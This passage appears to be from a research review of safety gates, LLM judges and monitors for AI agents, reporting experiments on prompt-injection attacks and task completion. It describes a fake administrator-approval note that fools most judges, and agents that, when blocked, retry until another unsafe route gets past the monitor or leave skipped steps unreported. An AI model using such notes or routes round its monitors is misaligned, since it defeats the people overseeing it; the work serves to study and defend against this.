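A gate that can substitute actions can't enforce any more policies than one that can only block them. A gate that must leave obedient agents alone may substitute an action only where it would otherwise have to block one, and blocking already prevents the violation. However, a substitute may allow some useful work to get done.

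A set of rules can also contain mistakes, such as a rule that can never apply. Ray proves that no program can detect such a rule in every case if the rules may use two counters that go both up and down. Detection is always possible in principle for a more limited language, in which counters only increase and each is compared with a fixed number. That language can express spending limits and withdrawn permissions.

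### When the judge makes mistakes

Some questions, such as whether an email contains private information, have no exact test because they depend on meaning. For these, the gate needs a judge, usually another language model, that gives each action a risk score. A stricter threshold lets fewer unsafe actions through but blocks more safe ones. Ray shows that, for a single decision, the available information determines the best possible trade-off between these two errors, and no combination of judges using the same information can beat it.

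Like a shield's risk per step, a judge's small chance of error on each action accumulates over many actions. If an agent proposes ten violations and the judge's errors are independent, the judge can miss at most about 0.5 per cent of violations if the chance that any gets through is to stay below 5 per cent.

Conformal calibration can set a judge's blocking threshold from examples of violations. Ray tried this with 23 judges on 132 short instructions, of which 35 were attacks. When missed attacks were limited to 5 per cent, every judge had to block every instruction. This may reflect the sample size more than the judges, because each split used half of the attacks, 17 or 18, for calibration, and the standard method needs at least 19 for a 5 per cent limit. With a 10 per cent limit, one of the better judges missed 1 per cent of the attacks but blocked 78 per cent of the harmless instructions.

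The calibration also assumes that future violations resemble the examples. When Ray added a short note to the judges' input that claimed an administrator's approval, the share of attacks missed rose by 20 to 60 percentage points for 8 of the 11 judges.

Another experiment tested two gates that run alongside an agent, one using a language model with 3 billion parameters and the other using one with 7 billion. The agent faced 949 tasks in which attackers had planted instructions in the material it read.

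| Gate | Calls blocked | Successful attacks | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 4.7% | 25.4% |
| 7-billion model | 12% | 3.2% | 24.3% |
| 3-billion model | 78% | 0.4% | 18.0% |

The smaller model stopped nearly all the attacks by blocking most of what the agent tried to do. The larger one interfered much less, but its effect on attacks could have been due to chance.

In a separate comparison on 389 tasks, the 3-billion gate prevented 34 attacks that succeeded without it, but 5 others succeeded only with it. For the 7-billion gate, the figures were 29 and 22. Blocking an action changes what the agent reads and therefore what it proposes next, although some of these differences may be due to randomness in the agent's output. Ray proves that recordings of an agent without a gate can't, in general, predict how well a gate will work, because two agents may behave identically until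 the first block, and then one stops while the other tries a different violation.

### Blocking actions without finishing the task

Dantas and colleagues describe a study of agents that carry out transactions for customers, in which a monitor blocked 94 per cent of unsafe actions. In most settings, the agents still completed fewer than 5 per cent of their tasks both safely and correctly, because when blocked, they retried and found other unsafe routes.

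The two figures are compatible because they count different things. If each unsafe attempt has a 6 per cent chance of getting past the monitor, an agent that makes 12 attempts has about a 52 per cent chance of getting at least one through. An agent whose 12 attempts are all blocked has done nothing unsafe but hasn't finished its task either. Dantas and colleagues therefore recommend measuring the share of tasks that end both safely and correctly.

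The size of the effect is uncertain, since the 5 per cent figure comes from a single study, and the review gives most of its main conclusions the lowest grade for strength of evidence. But ProbGuard's household results and Ray's stricter gate also show, in other settings, that preventing unsafe actions is much easier than getting the work done safely.

### Refusing, revising or doing less

A system that can't carry out a request as given can refuse it, offer a safer version or do only part of it. ProbGuard provides the most direct comparison of refusing with revising. At the same threshold of 0.9, warning the agent instead of stopping it raised the share of completed tasks from 10.4 to 47.7 per cent, but also raised the share of unsafe runs from 2.6 to 14.1 per cent. The warning lists the rule at risk, the current state and the evidence for the prediction, and prompts the agent to find a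 different way of doing the task without changing the user's goal.

When the parts of a task are separate, doing only some of them can be the best response. Bensalem and colleagues describe a hypothetical care robot that has to visit Rooms 12, 15 and 18. If Room 15 is closed for a medical procedure, their design blocks that visit and keeps the rest of the plan. The caregiver then needs to know that one patient is still waiting. As with robots that substitute one goal for another, an unreported change is more dangerous than a reported one, and a fluent written summary could easily hide it.

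Agents also skip required steps when nothing has blocked them. *SkillSentry* (Lu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding agent that had to calculate the correlation between consumer spending and investment. The instructions required it to convert the two series to the same frequency first. The agent had done this correctly before, but in some later runs it skipped the conversion and got the wrong answer.

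SkillSentry compares the agent's actions with a list of required steps and accepts the final answer only when all of them are complete. It also gives advice at each step. Across 15 kinds of task, it raised the success rate by an average of 24.1 per cent. The system is meant to make agents reliable, not safe, but a user could also use the list to see which steps a safety monitor had prevented.

A safety monitor and a completion check can conflict. If the monitor blocks a required step and the completion check keeps prompting the agent to continue, the agent will look for another route, which may also be unsafe. The agent needs a way to end the task by reporting that it could not finish, and both checks have to accept that report.
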